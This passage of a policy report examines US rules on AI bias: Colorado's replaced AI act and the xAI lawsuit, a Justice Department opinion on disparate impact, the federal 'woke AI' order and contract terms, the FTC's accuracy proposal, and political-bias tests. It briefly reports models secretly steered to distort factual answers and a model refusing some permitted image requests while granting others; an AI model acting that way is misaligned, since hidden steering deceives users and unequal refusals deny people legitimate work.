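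The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. In its filing, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department said that deployers must monitor a system's results and correct them even if no court has found a violation. Because some differences between groups are inevitable, it argued, deployers would adjust their systems until the differences disappeared, and "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance."

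The Justice Department (2026) also objected to the exemption, which its announcement described as an explicit carve-out for discriminatory algorithms designed to advance diversity. That description leaves out the words about expanding a pool, the wording that made the exemption's scope uncertain. The exemption also applied only to this act, so a bank that set a lower standard for one race could still have broken federal lending law. Even so, the state's law against discrimination treated some group-conscious uses of AI more leniently because of their purpose, and the state would have had to justify this in court.

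### What replaced the act

The legislature repealed the act before the court could rule on it, and Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the main changes. The new act drops the duty of care and the requirements for risk management policies, impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the attorney general. It also drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination, including its exemption for diversity.

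The new act mainly gives rights to individuals. Suppose a company in Denver uses software to rank job applicants, and a woman with a low rank does not get an interview. The company must have told applicants that it uses such software, for example in a notice on its jobs page. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must explain the decision, the software's role in it and her rights. If the software recorded two years of experience when she has twelve, she can have the error corrected. She can also ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to change the decision and does not simply defer to the software. The company has to provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

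She cannot demand a correction to the score itself, because the right covers facts, not predictions or opinions. She also cannot learn from the explanation whether the software ranks women lower in general. That would require comparing many applicants, and the new act does not require the company to do this. Similarly, an accurate explanation of one patient's score would not have revealed the fault in the hospital cost algorithm.

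| | New York City's Local Law 144 | Colorado's 2024 act (repealed) | Colorado's 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check for discrimination | Yearly outside audit | Yearly impact assessment | None required |
| Published | Impact ratios | Summary of how risks are managed | Notice that the system is in use |
| New duty to prevent discrimination | No | Reasonable care | No |
| Explanation after a rejection | No | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
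| Human review of a rejection | No | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

It is harder to avoid Colorado's new act than New York's law by involving a person in the decision. The act applies if software "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A recruiter who weighs a score equally with a résumé could fall outside New York's law but still be covered in Colorado. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act, but Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human decision-making.

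People who believe a system discriminated against them can still sue under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. If they win, the new act has the court divide liability between developer and deployer by their share of the fault, so a developer found 70% responsible for $100,000 in damages would owe $70,000. Developers are generally not liable when a customer uses a system in a way the developer did not intend or document. The act also voids contract terms that would shift one side's liability for discrimination onto the other, so a vendor cannot use its standard contract to make customers pay for faults in its model.

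Only the attorney general can enforce the notice and review requirements. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The act exempts some uses, such as fraud prevention, and largely exempts health care providers covered by federal privacy law.

### Where the rules and the lawsuit stand

The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A court order of 27 April 2026 bars Attorney General Weiser from beginning an investigation or other enforcement over any violation that occurs before, or within 14 days after, the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order applies to the new act because it covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, and it protects others besides xAI.

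xAI must file its request within 28 days of the state's final adoption of rules under the new act. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, last updated on 16 November, shows neither a request nor a ruling. If the rules became final on 31 December, xAI would have until 28 January to file. If the court then ruled on 31 March, companies could not face penalties for anything they did before mid-April.

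Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on 11 August. The draft offered a low and a high threshold for deciding when software's influence on a decision is more than trivial, according to 葉's (2026) Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October.

Businesses and consumer groups want opposite changes to the draft rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of companies' obligations. Weiser's office had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw points out that this promise would not bind future decisions. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*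 reports similar requests from technology and banking groups. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other advocacy groups asked for stronger rules.

Jena Griswold, Colorado's secretary of state, will soon replace Weiser as attorney general. She won the November election, according to Law360's *What To Know About Colo. AG-Elect Jena Griswold*.

Much of what xAI and the Justice Department challenged no longer exists, including the duty of care and the diversity exemption, so there is less to challenge on equal protection grounds. The court order allows xAI to amend its complaint, and xAI could still object that the new notices and documents are compelled speech, or that "materially influence" is vague. It has made a similar free speech argument against a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A district court refused to suspend that law and xAI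 has appealed, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports. The California decision does not bind a court in Colorado.

A July 2026 federal proposal still cites the repealed act as an example of state interference with AI (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### Does liability push employers to use race?

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel makes the same objection to federal employment law in its 9 June 2026 opinion on Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

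The office's reasoning depends on how much it costs an employer to defend a practice. Under the EEOC's 1978 guidelines, an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact is expected to show that the process predicts or reflects job performance. The office counts between 19 and 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the kind of study. Suppose a study would cost $200,000, but the employer could avoid it by spending $5,000 to interview ten more people from the group with the lower selection rate. The interviews are much cheaper, and the simplest way to add them is to choose the ten people by race.

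In *Ricci*, this pressure led New Haven to discard its promotion exam for fear of a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that an employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact before it takes a race-based step to avoid that liability. Employers therefore face legal risk whether they give in to the pressure or resist it.

That risk has grown since the Supreme Court ruled in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) that members of a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard when they sue for discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that disparate-impact law protects white people and men as much as anyone else, and that a wish for a diverse workforce is not a business necessity. A man could therefore use disparate-impact law to challenge a hiring program that favoured women.

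It is harder to establish how often employers respond to the threat of liability by using race. The office supports its argument with court cases and legal commentary but gives no figures on employers' behaviour. Some hiring models slightly favour women and black candidates, but nobody has shown why, so these preferences are not evidence of legal pressure. If employers were adjusting results to avoid liability, an unusual number of the impact ratios in New York's audits would fall just above 0.8. But 18 audits are too few to show such a pattern, and employers chose whether to publish them.

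### How the office would narrow the law

The Office of Legal Counsel does not say that disparate-impact liability must end. It argues that the Constitution allows it only as a way to uncover practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination. It therefore proposes three limits:

1. An employer needs to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose.
2. The person suing must prove that a specific practice caused the gap, and cannot rely on a difference in the make-up of the workforce.
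3. That person must also identify an alternative that has less disparate impact and serves the employer equally well, including in its cost.

The first limit would change the law most. The office would presume that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high school graduation requirements are related to the job. Yet the Supreme Court rejected a high school requirement and an intelligence test in *Griggs*. The office reconciles its position with that case by pointing to signs that Duke Power intended to discriminate. The company had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new test on the day Title VII took effect.

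Those facts make deliberate discrimination plausible, but the Court did not base its decision on them, and it accepted the lower courts' finding of no discriminatory intent. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Court said that the worker must disprove the employer's business justification. Congress strengthened disparate-impact law in 1991 by placing the burden of proof on the employer. An employer could easily meet that burden if it had to show only that a practice is helpful.

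The office has better support for its concern about quotas. In *Wards Cove*, the Supreme Court warned that if statistics alone could establish a case, many employers would see quotas as their only practical option. In 2015, the Court allowed disparate-impact claims under housing law but said liability based only on a statistical gap would raise serious constitutional questions. The office also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), which limited part of the Voting Rights Act to cases where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The Court has not applied that limit to employment, so the office is predicting what it would do.

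### Choosing an equally good method

Supporters of disparate-impact law reply that an employer can reduce a gap without preferring anyone by race, by looking for another method that selects good workers equally well and excludes fewer people from one group. Suppose one hiring program relies heavily on an unbroken employment record and another on a short work test. Both assess 80% of applicants correctly, but their impact ratios are 0.62 and 0.83. The employer can adopt the second, which has no data on race and gives the same score to everyone who submits the same application and test. The hospital researchers did something similar when they made their algorithm predict illness instead of cost.

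This reply fits the third limit well. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can support a strong inference that an employer's stated reason is a pretext for discrimination. But its objection to race-neutral steps meant to alter the racial balance applies here too. So it seems that if an employer compares the two programs' impact ratios, keeping the first program could suggest discrimination against black applicants, and switching because of the ratio could count as discrimination against white ones.

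Under *Ricci*, whether an employer may change a test to reduce racial disparities can depend on when it makes the change. The Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to provide a fair opportunity for people of every race. New Haven acted after the exam, when it knew who had passed and who would lose a chance of promotion. A company that compares programs during development has not yet promised anyone a job on the basis of a score. It would be in a weaker legal position if it ran a program on real applicants and then replaced it to change the racial make-up of the shortlist.

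The employer's purpose could still matter. The office bases its view of race-neutral steps partly on Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia school's admissions policy. A dissent does not bind courts, but it may indicate how some justices would decide a later case. An employer could strengthen its defence by recording reasons unrelated to race, such as that a work test measures ability to do the job more directly than an employment record does.

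Cases are harder when the alternative is slightly worse. If the second program were right about 79% of applicants instead of 80%, it would make ten more mistakes in every thousand decisions. Under the EEOC's guidelines, employers should prefer the method with less adverse impact when two methods are "substantially equally valid", which might include these two. Under the office's third limit, the employer could keep the first program and would win even if the difference in cost or effectiveness were reasonably debatable. Developers can train hundreds of models at little cost, so they will often face such choices.

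If a developer trains 100 models and picks the one with the best impact ratio on a few hundred old applications, that model's advantage will be partly luck, and its ratio will probably be worse for new applicants. The developer should check the chosen model on applications that were not used in the search.

There may also be no equally good alternative. If two groups differ in a skill that the job requires, every accurate test of that skill will show a gap. An employer can then keep the test and defend it as necessary, widen recruitment or offer training. Lowering the standard for one group would be disparate treatment. The office's concern is most convincing when a good test produces a gap but is expensive to defend, because searching for an alternative does not help the employer. Reducing the cost of proving a test valid would address that problem without protecting employers that use invalid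 tests.

### Private lawsuits after the opinion

Courts do not have to follow the opinion, so an applicant suing under Title VII can still rely on *Griggs* and the 1991 statute. Employers' lawyers will cite the opinion, and a judge who finds it persuasive may adopt its limits. Until a higher court settles the matter, the same hiring program could be lawful in one part of the country and unlawful in another.

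Even under the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, an applicant can use statistics as part of the evidence of intentional discrimination. The office leaves age discrimination out of its analysis because the Constitution does not require courts to review distinctions by age as strictly as distinctions by race. Its constitutional argument therefore does not directly apply to the age claims against Workday in Mobley's case.

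If the EEOC stops pursuing disparate-impact cases, applicants will have to bring more of them at their own expense. They will also need evidence about how a program treats whole groups, which individuals rarely have. New York's audits could supply some of that evidence if more employers published them. In Colorado, companies must keep compliance records for at least three years, and applicants who sue under state law may be able to get them through the court.

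## US federal rules on ideological neutrality and accuracy in AI

The Trump administration has acted against what it regards as ideological bias in AI through federal purchasing and regulation. Since 2025 it has required language models sold to federal agencies to be truthful and politically neutral. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed treating hidden steering of a model's answers as deception. Both policies rely on an idea of accuracy that is clear enough for a picture of Vikings but much less clear for a prediction about a job applicant.

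### The 2025 order on "woke AI"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) calls DEI "an existential threat to reliable AI" and lists four things that it covers in this context:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
- manipulating how a model's outputs represent races or sexes
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism
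- discriminating by race or sex.

Unlike distorting a fact, using a concept on this list does not in itself make an answer inaccurate, and some truthful answers need these concepts. If a user asks why employers called back fewer applicants with black-sounding names, a model that avoided mentioning unconscious bias would leave out an explanation that many researchers take seriously. However, the list appears in the order's statement of purpose, and the rules that follow do not ban particular concepts.

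The order gives three examples of the problem. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings in generated images, as Gemini did. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. A third generated advice not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first example is a factual error and the second is unequal treatment. The third is a moral judgement that most people would find absurd but that historical records cannot disprove.

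Federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", a model must be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

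This last clause gives developers considerable freedom. A company could tell its model to use varied examples when describing doctors, and publish that instruction where users can easily find it. Vendors can meet the disclosure requirement with documents such as the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. But the exception applies only to the neutrality principle. Publishing an instruction to describe Vikings as racially diverse would not make the resulting answers truthful.

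### From the order to contract terms

On 11 December 2025, the White House budget director, Russell Vought (2025), issued memo M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to tell agencies how to apply the order. The memo repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI" from the second, so the contract rule, at least as written, covers dogmas of any kind.

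Every new contract for a language model must include terms on the two principles, regardless of how the agency plans to use the model. Agencies should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and should do so before extending them. The requirements do not apply to national security systems, models that agencies obtain under free open-source licences, or AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own paperwork.

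| | What the agency asks the vendor for |
|---|---|
| Always | Acceptable use policy; a summary of the model, system or data; guides for users; a way for users to report outputs that break the principles |
| If the agency needs more | Training steps that affect factual accuracy; system prompts; content filters; results and methods of bias tests; changes that a reseller has made |

The longer list also covers changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the US federal government, including American states and foreign countries. A vendor that adjusted its model because of a Colorado law might therefore have to tell a federal buyer.

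Agencies should make these terms "material to eligibility and payment" so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under Trump's order, the vendor must then pay for removing the model. Neither document sets a pass mark or names a test that every model must take, so two agencies could reach different decisions from the same evidence about the same model.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies and give their staff a way to report biased outputs. The memo does not require them to publish the vendors' evidence, the complaints they receive or any decision to reject a model, so outsiders cannot easily judge what changed after the deadline. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

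The rules fit the order's main and best-known example poorly, because that example involved pictures and the order defines a language model as one that produces natural-language responses. For image generators, agencies need only use the memo, where practicable, to guide their requests for documents.

### The FTC's argument about deception

Trump's 2025 order said the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market. He moved closer to such regulation in a second order, Executive Order 14365, which he signed on the day of the budget office's memo. According to *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Kevin Moriarty, 2026), the second order gave the FTC 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models". The FTC published its proposal on 1 July 2026, more than three months late.

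Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, two law firms' analyses, set out the reasoning:

1. AI companies have told consumers, explicitly or implicitly, that their systems give the best answers that technology and resources allow.
2. Consumers therefore expect a system to aim for accuracy unless the company clearly tells them otherwise.
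3. A company that secretly steers answers towards another goal misleads consumers about something important, which is deception under Section 5 of the FTC Act.
4. The company's motive makes no difference, so a wish to comply with state law is no defence.
5. If a state law requires such deception, it conflicts with the FTC Act and federal law overrides it.

The FTC's main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the company sees as "historical injustices". Mistakes that result from a model's technical limits do not in themselves break the law, although a company could break it by misrepresenting how often they occur.

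The FTC cites advertising as evidence for the first step. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the examples include xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion" and Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Grok's slogan supports the FTC's reading well, but Claude's is more ambiguous because a customer who buys a "safe" product might expect its developer to have restricted some answers.

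The FTC also cites a figure of over 90% to show that people trust AI. Steptoe describes it as how often consumers accept an answer without further checking, while PPC Land describes it as the share of users who do not check. These measures differ, because if everyone checked one answer in ten, the first would be 90% and the second zero. The second step depends on what people believe a developer was aiming for, which neither measures.

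### Colorado and the disclosure route

Colorado's AI law is the FTC's main example of a state law that might force companies to deceive. The FTC argues that the state's 2024 act required developers to avoid outputs that might lead to disparate impact, including through a customer's foreseeable use of those outputs. According to PPC Land, the FTC acknowledged in a footnote that Colorado had since "materially revised" the law, but said the new version "poses many of the same concerns" because a developer could still be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product.

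The new act is a weaker example than the old one would have been, because it has no duty of care and leaves discrimination itself to Colorado's existing laws. If liability under those laws is enough to create a conflict with federal law, the FTC's argument could threaten any state discrimination law that covers disparate impact, including laws written long before anyone used AI to screen applicants.

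A company can avoid the charge of deception by telling people what its system prioritises. The notice must be prominent and persistent enough to change what they expect. A line in the terms of service would not be enough, and neither would a single notice that later advertising contradicts. Arnold & Porter notes that the company may also have to inform people it uses the system on, such as its employees.

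Suppose a vendor adjusts its hiring software to narrow gaps between groups. It could state beside every ranking that the scores reflect this adjustment as well as predicted performance, and an employer who read that would know what it was buying. It is less clear whether the vendor could say only that its product complies with discrimination law, a natural claim that reveals little about the scores.

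The disclosure route also undermines the fifth step. Under one form of preemption, federal law overrides a state law if a company cannot obey both. Steptoe points out that a company that discloses its adjustment can obey both. The FTC could rely instead on a broader doctrine, under which federal law also overrides state laws that obstruct its purpose. Arnold & Porter suggests that the agency might argue that Colorado makes hidden distortion more likely by pushing developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court has ruled on either argument.

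The proposal appeared in the Federal Register on 7 July under the title *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), with comments due by 31 July. Even a final version would not have the force of a regulation. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an analysis by the law firm BCLP, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. To punish a company, the FTC would still have to prove that the company broke the FTC Act.

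### The case for the proposal

Supporters of a disclosure rule can make a good argument without claiming that any model is free of bias. People ask chatbots about their health, money and relationships, and usually cannot see the instructions behind an answer. If a developer hides a political aim, users cannot allow for it as they would with a newspaper whose politics they know. Disclosure lets developers keep their values and lets users decide whether to trust them. The rule would also apply to a company that secretly steered its model to the right.

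The FTC (2026) announced the proposal after a 2-0 vote. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency wanted to hear about "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends". In its comment, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Washington think tank FDD similarly treats the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because these systems increasingly shape how Americans get information.

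Arnold & Porter expects part of the industry to welcome the FTC's proposal as a federal argument against a growing number of differing state rules. But the proposal creates a new risk for developers, and for businesses that adapt a leading model for their own customers without controlling how it was built.

### Biased data and the meaning of accuracy

The attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia asked the FTC to drop the proposal. In their joint comment (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026), they agree that companies should answer for what they say about their products. But they reject the idea that a model is neutral until someone interferes with it, arguing that developers shape a model throughout and that its training data can be biased. They say correcting that bias can make a model more accurate, and cite a report on genetic risk scores that work less well for patients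 who are not white because the training data came mostly from one racial group.

The dispute is clearest when a model learns from past decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women applied for a job, and recruiters hired 50 of the men and 30 of the women. A hiring model learns to reproduce all of those decisions. Its developer then adjusts it to also recommend the 20 women with the next highest scores.

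The hiring record does not show whether the adjustment is a correction or a distortion. The recruiters may have judged everyone correctly, or they may have overlooked 20 women who would have done the job well. This example assumes that, in the second case, the adjusted model finds exactly those 20.

| | Matches the recruiters' decisions | Right about who would do the job well, if recruiters made no mistakes | Right about who would do the job well, if recruiters overlooked 20 good women |
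|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Adjusted model | 90% | 90% | 100% |

The adjustment lowers the model's accuracy by ten percentage points in both cases when measured against the record, but when measured against the applicants' ability, it makes the model worse in one case and better in the other. A regulator who saw only the accuracy against the record could not tell which had happened. To find out, the employer would need separate evidence, such as work tests or a trial period for some of the applicants whom the recruiters would have rejected.

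The FTC's own standard depends on what the user wants. An employer who buys hiring software wants to find good workers, which may require departing from its recruiters' habits. If the recruiters overlooked good women, a vendor misleads customers by advertising the unadjusted model as the best way to find talent. The FTC's complaint about a secret adjustment is justified if the recruiters were right. The hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness shows that the first kind of error does occur.

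Some opponents of the proposal overstate their case. The proposal targets undisclosed steering, but the National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of making the broader claim that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. The middle column of the table shows that adjusting a model to comply with discrimination law can reduce its accuracy, although the attorneys general say it does not.

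Chatbots have a different form of the same problem. A language model learns to predict text, and common claims are sometimes false. If most of the training text repeats a myth about a group, a model that repeats the myth predicts the text correctly but misinforms the user. Training the model to give the right answer is also deliberate steering, though presumably not the kind the FTC means.

### Should the government judge what is true?

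Other objections do not depend on how accuracy is measured. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed joint comments with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future (2026). In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026), the group argues that the government may not be "the arbiter of truth" and should focus on protecting consumers.

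The FTC would probably reply that it is policing misleading advertising, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply works better when a company has made a specific claim that a test can disprove than when it has promised to be objective. To show that a model's account of affirmative action or immigration is an ideological distortion, the FTC would have to say what an undistorted account is. Arnold & Porter expects industry to argue that terms such as "objectivity" and "ideological objectives" are so vague that officials could punish views they dislike.

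xAI has already argued against Colorado that a developer's choices about training are editorial decisions. If a court accepted this, other developers could use the same argument against the FTC. The free speech concern also crosses party lines. The ICLE, a research centre that applies economics to law, devoted its comment to constitutional limits on regulating AI. At the libertarian Cato Institute, Inserra, Huddleston and Londoño (2026) object that replacing many regulators with one solves nothing if the result "still burdens innovation and expression."

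Civil rights groups are more concerned about discrimination. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organisations urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. The attorneys general give examples of discrimination that companies might stop checking for if they saw every correction as a legal risk. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected applicants above a certain age. The Justice Department settled with another company in February 2026 over AI-generated job advertisements that excluded US workers. The attorneys general argue that customers would expect a hiring product to obey the law, so changes that make it lawful do not deceive them.

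They also deny that the FTC can override state law with a policy statement. Only Congress or the courts can settle the matter. Unlike the federal law on cigarette advertising, the FTC Act has no clause that expressly displaces state law. The FTC concedes this but argues that a conflict with federal law would displace state law anyway, and it would have to persuade a judge of that.

### The end of the FTC's disparate-impact cases

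In August 2026 the FTC decided to stop bringing disparate-impact cases. It had brought them under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids discrimination in lending, and since 2022 had also treated some discrimination as an unfair practice under Section 5. The *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims* argues that neither law allows such cases, and that fear of them pushes businesses to balance their results by race. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had made a similar argument about employment.

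The FTC also objects to the statistics. When a lender has no record of its customers' race, investigators often infer it from surnames and addresses. This method may classify a black customer as white if they have a common English surname and live in a mostly white area. The FTC is right that such errors weaken the evidence, but nobody could measure the gap without some estimate of race.

The FTC will still bring cases against lenders that intentionally treat people differently. It also agreed to relax obligations from earlier cases for two car dealers, Napleton and Passport, and for one person formerly associated with a third dealer. The new policy does not override state laws or bind other agencies.

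Together, this decision and the accuracy proposal leave some unequal error rates unaddressed. Suppose a lending model wrongly rejects 10% of reliable white borrowers and 20% of reliable black borrowers because it has less information about the second group. The FTC would not bring a disparate-impact case. It also would not normally call the errors deceptive, since they come from technical limits rather than a hidden aim. But if the developer secretly lowered the approval threshold for black applicants, the FTC could object to both the secrecy and the different treatment. The developer's safest course would be to collect better information, such as records of rent payments, and use it for everyone, which neither policy forbids or requires.

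### Tests of political even-handedness

Two leading developers published tests of political bias soon after Trump's 2025 order. OpenAI's test, from October 2025, has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions per topic ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A second model grades the tested model's answers for five faults: presenting political opinions as its own, covering only one side, amplifying the user's slant, dismissing the user's view, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors.

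It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed signs of political bias. Most conversations are not about politics, so this figure is a poor measure of bias in those that are. If one response in a hundred were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 1% of political responses showed signs of bias.

Anthropic's test, from November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. One request might ask for an essay supporting a Republican health policy, and the other for one supporting a Democratic policy. A grading model checks whether the two answers show equal depth and effort, whether they acknowledge opposing arguments, and whether the tested model refuses either request. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5,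 one of the models in the comparison, so small differences between the top scores mean little. All these models have since had successors.

Such tests measure balance, not truth. A model could get a perfect score for even-handedness by writing equally persuasive essays claiming that a tax cut paid for itself and that it did not, even if the public accounts supported only one of those claims. When a user asks which claim is correct, the order's truth-seeking principle requires the model to favour the one the evidence supports.

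Tests that use paired political requests also reveal almost nothing about demographic bias, because the requests differ in viewpoint and not in who is asking or who is being judged. A model might defend and criticise affirmative action equally well, yet rank a job applicant lower for graduating in 1996. It might treat Republicans and Democrats alike, yet rate someone lower for writing in African American English. Finding these biases requires matched applications or texts that differ only in a detail such as graduation year or dialect.

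Vought's memo gives paired political prompts as an example of a bias test that agencies can request, but it does not limit such tests to politics. An agency that wanted a model to sort letters from benefit claimants could also request a test that uses matched letters in two dialects.
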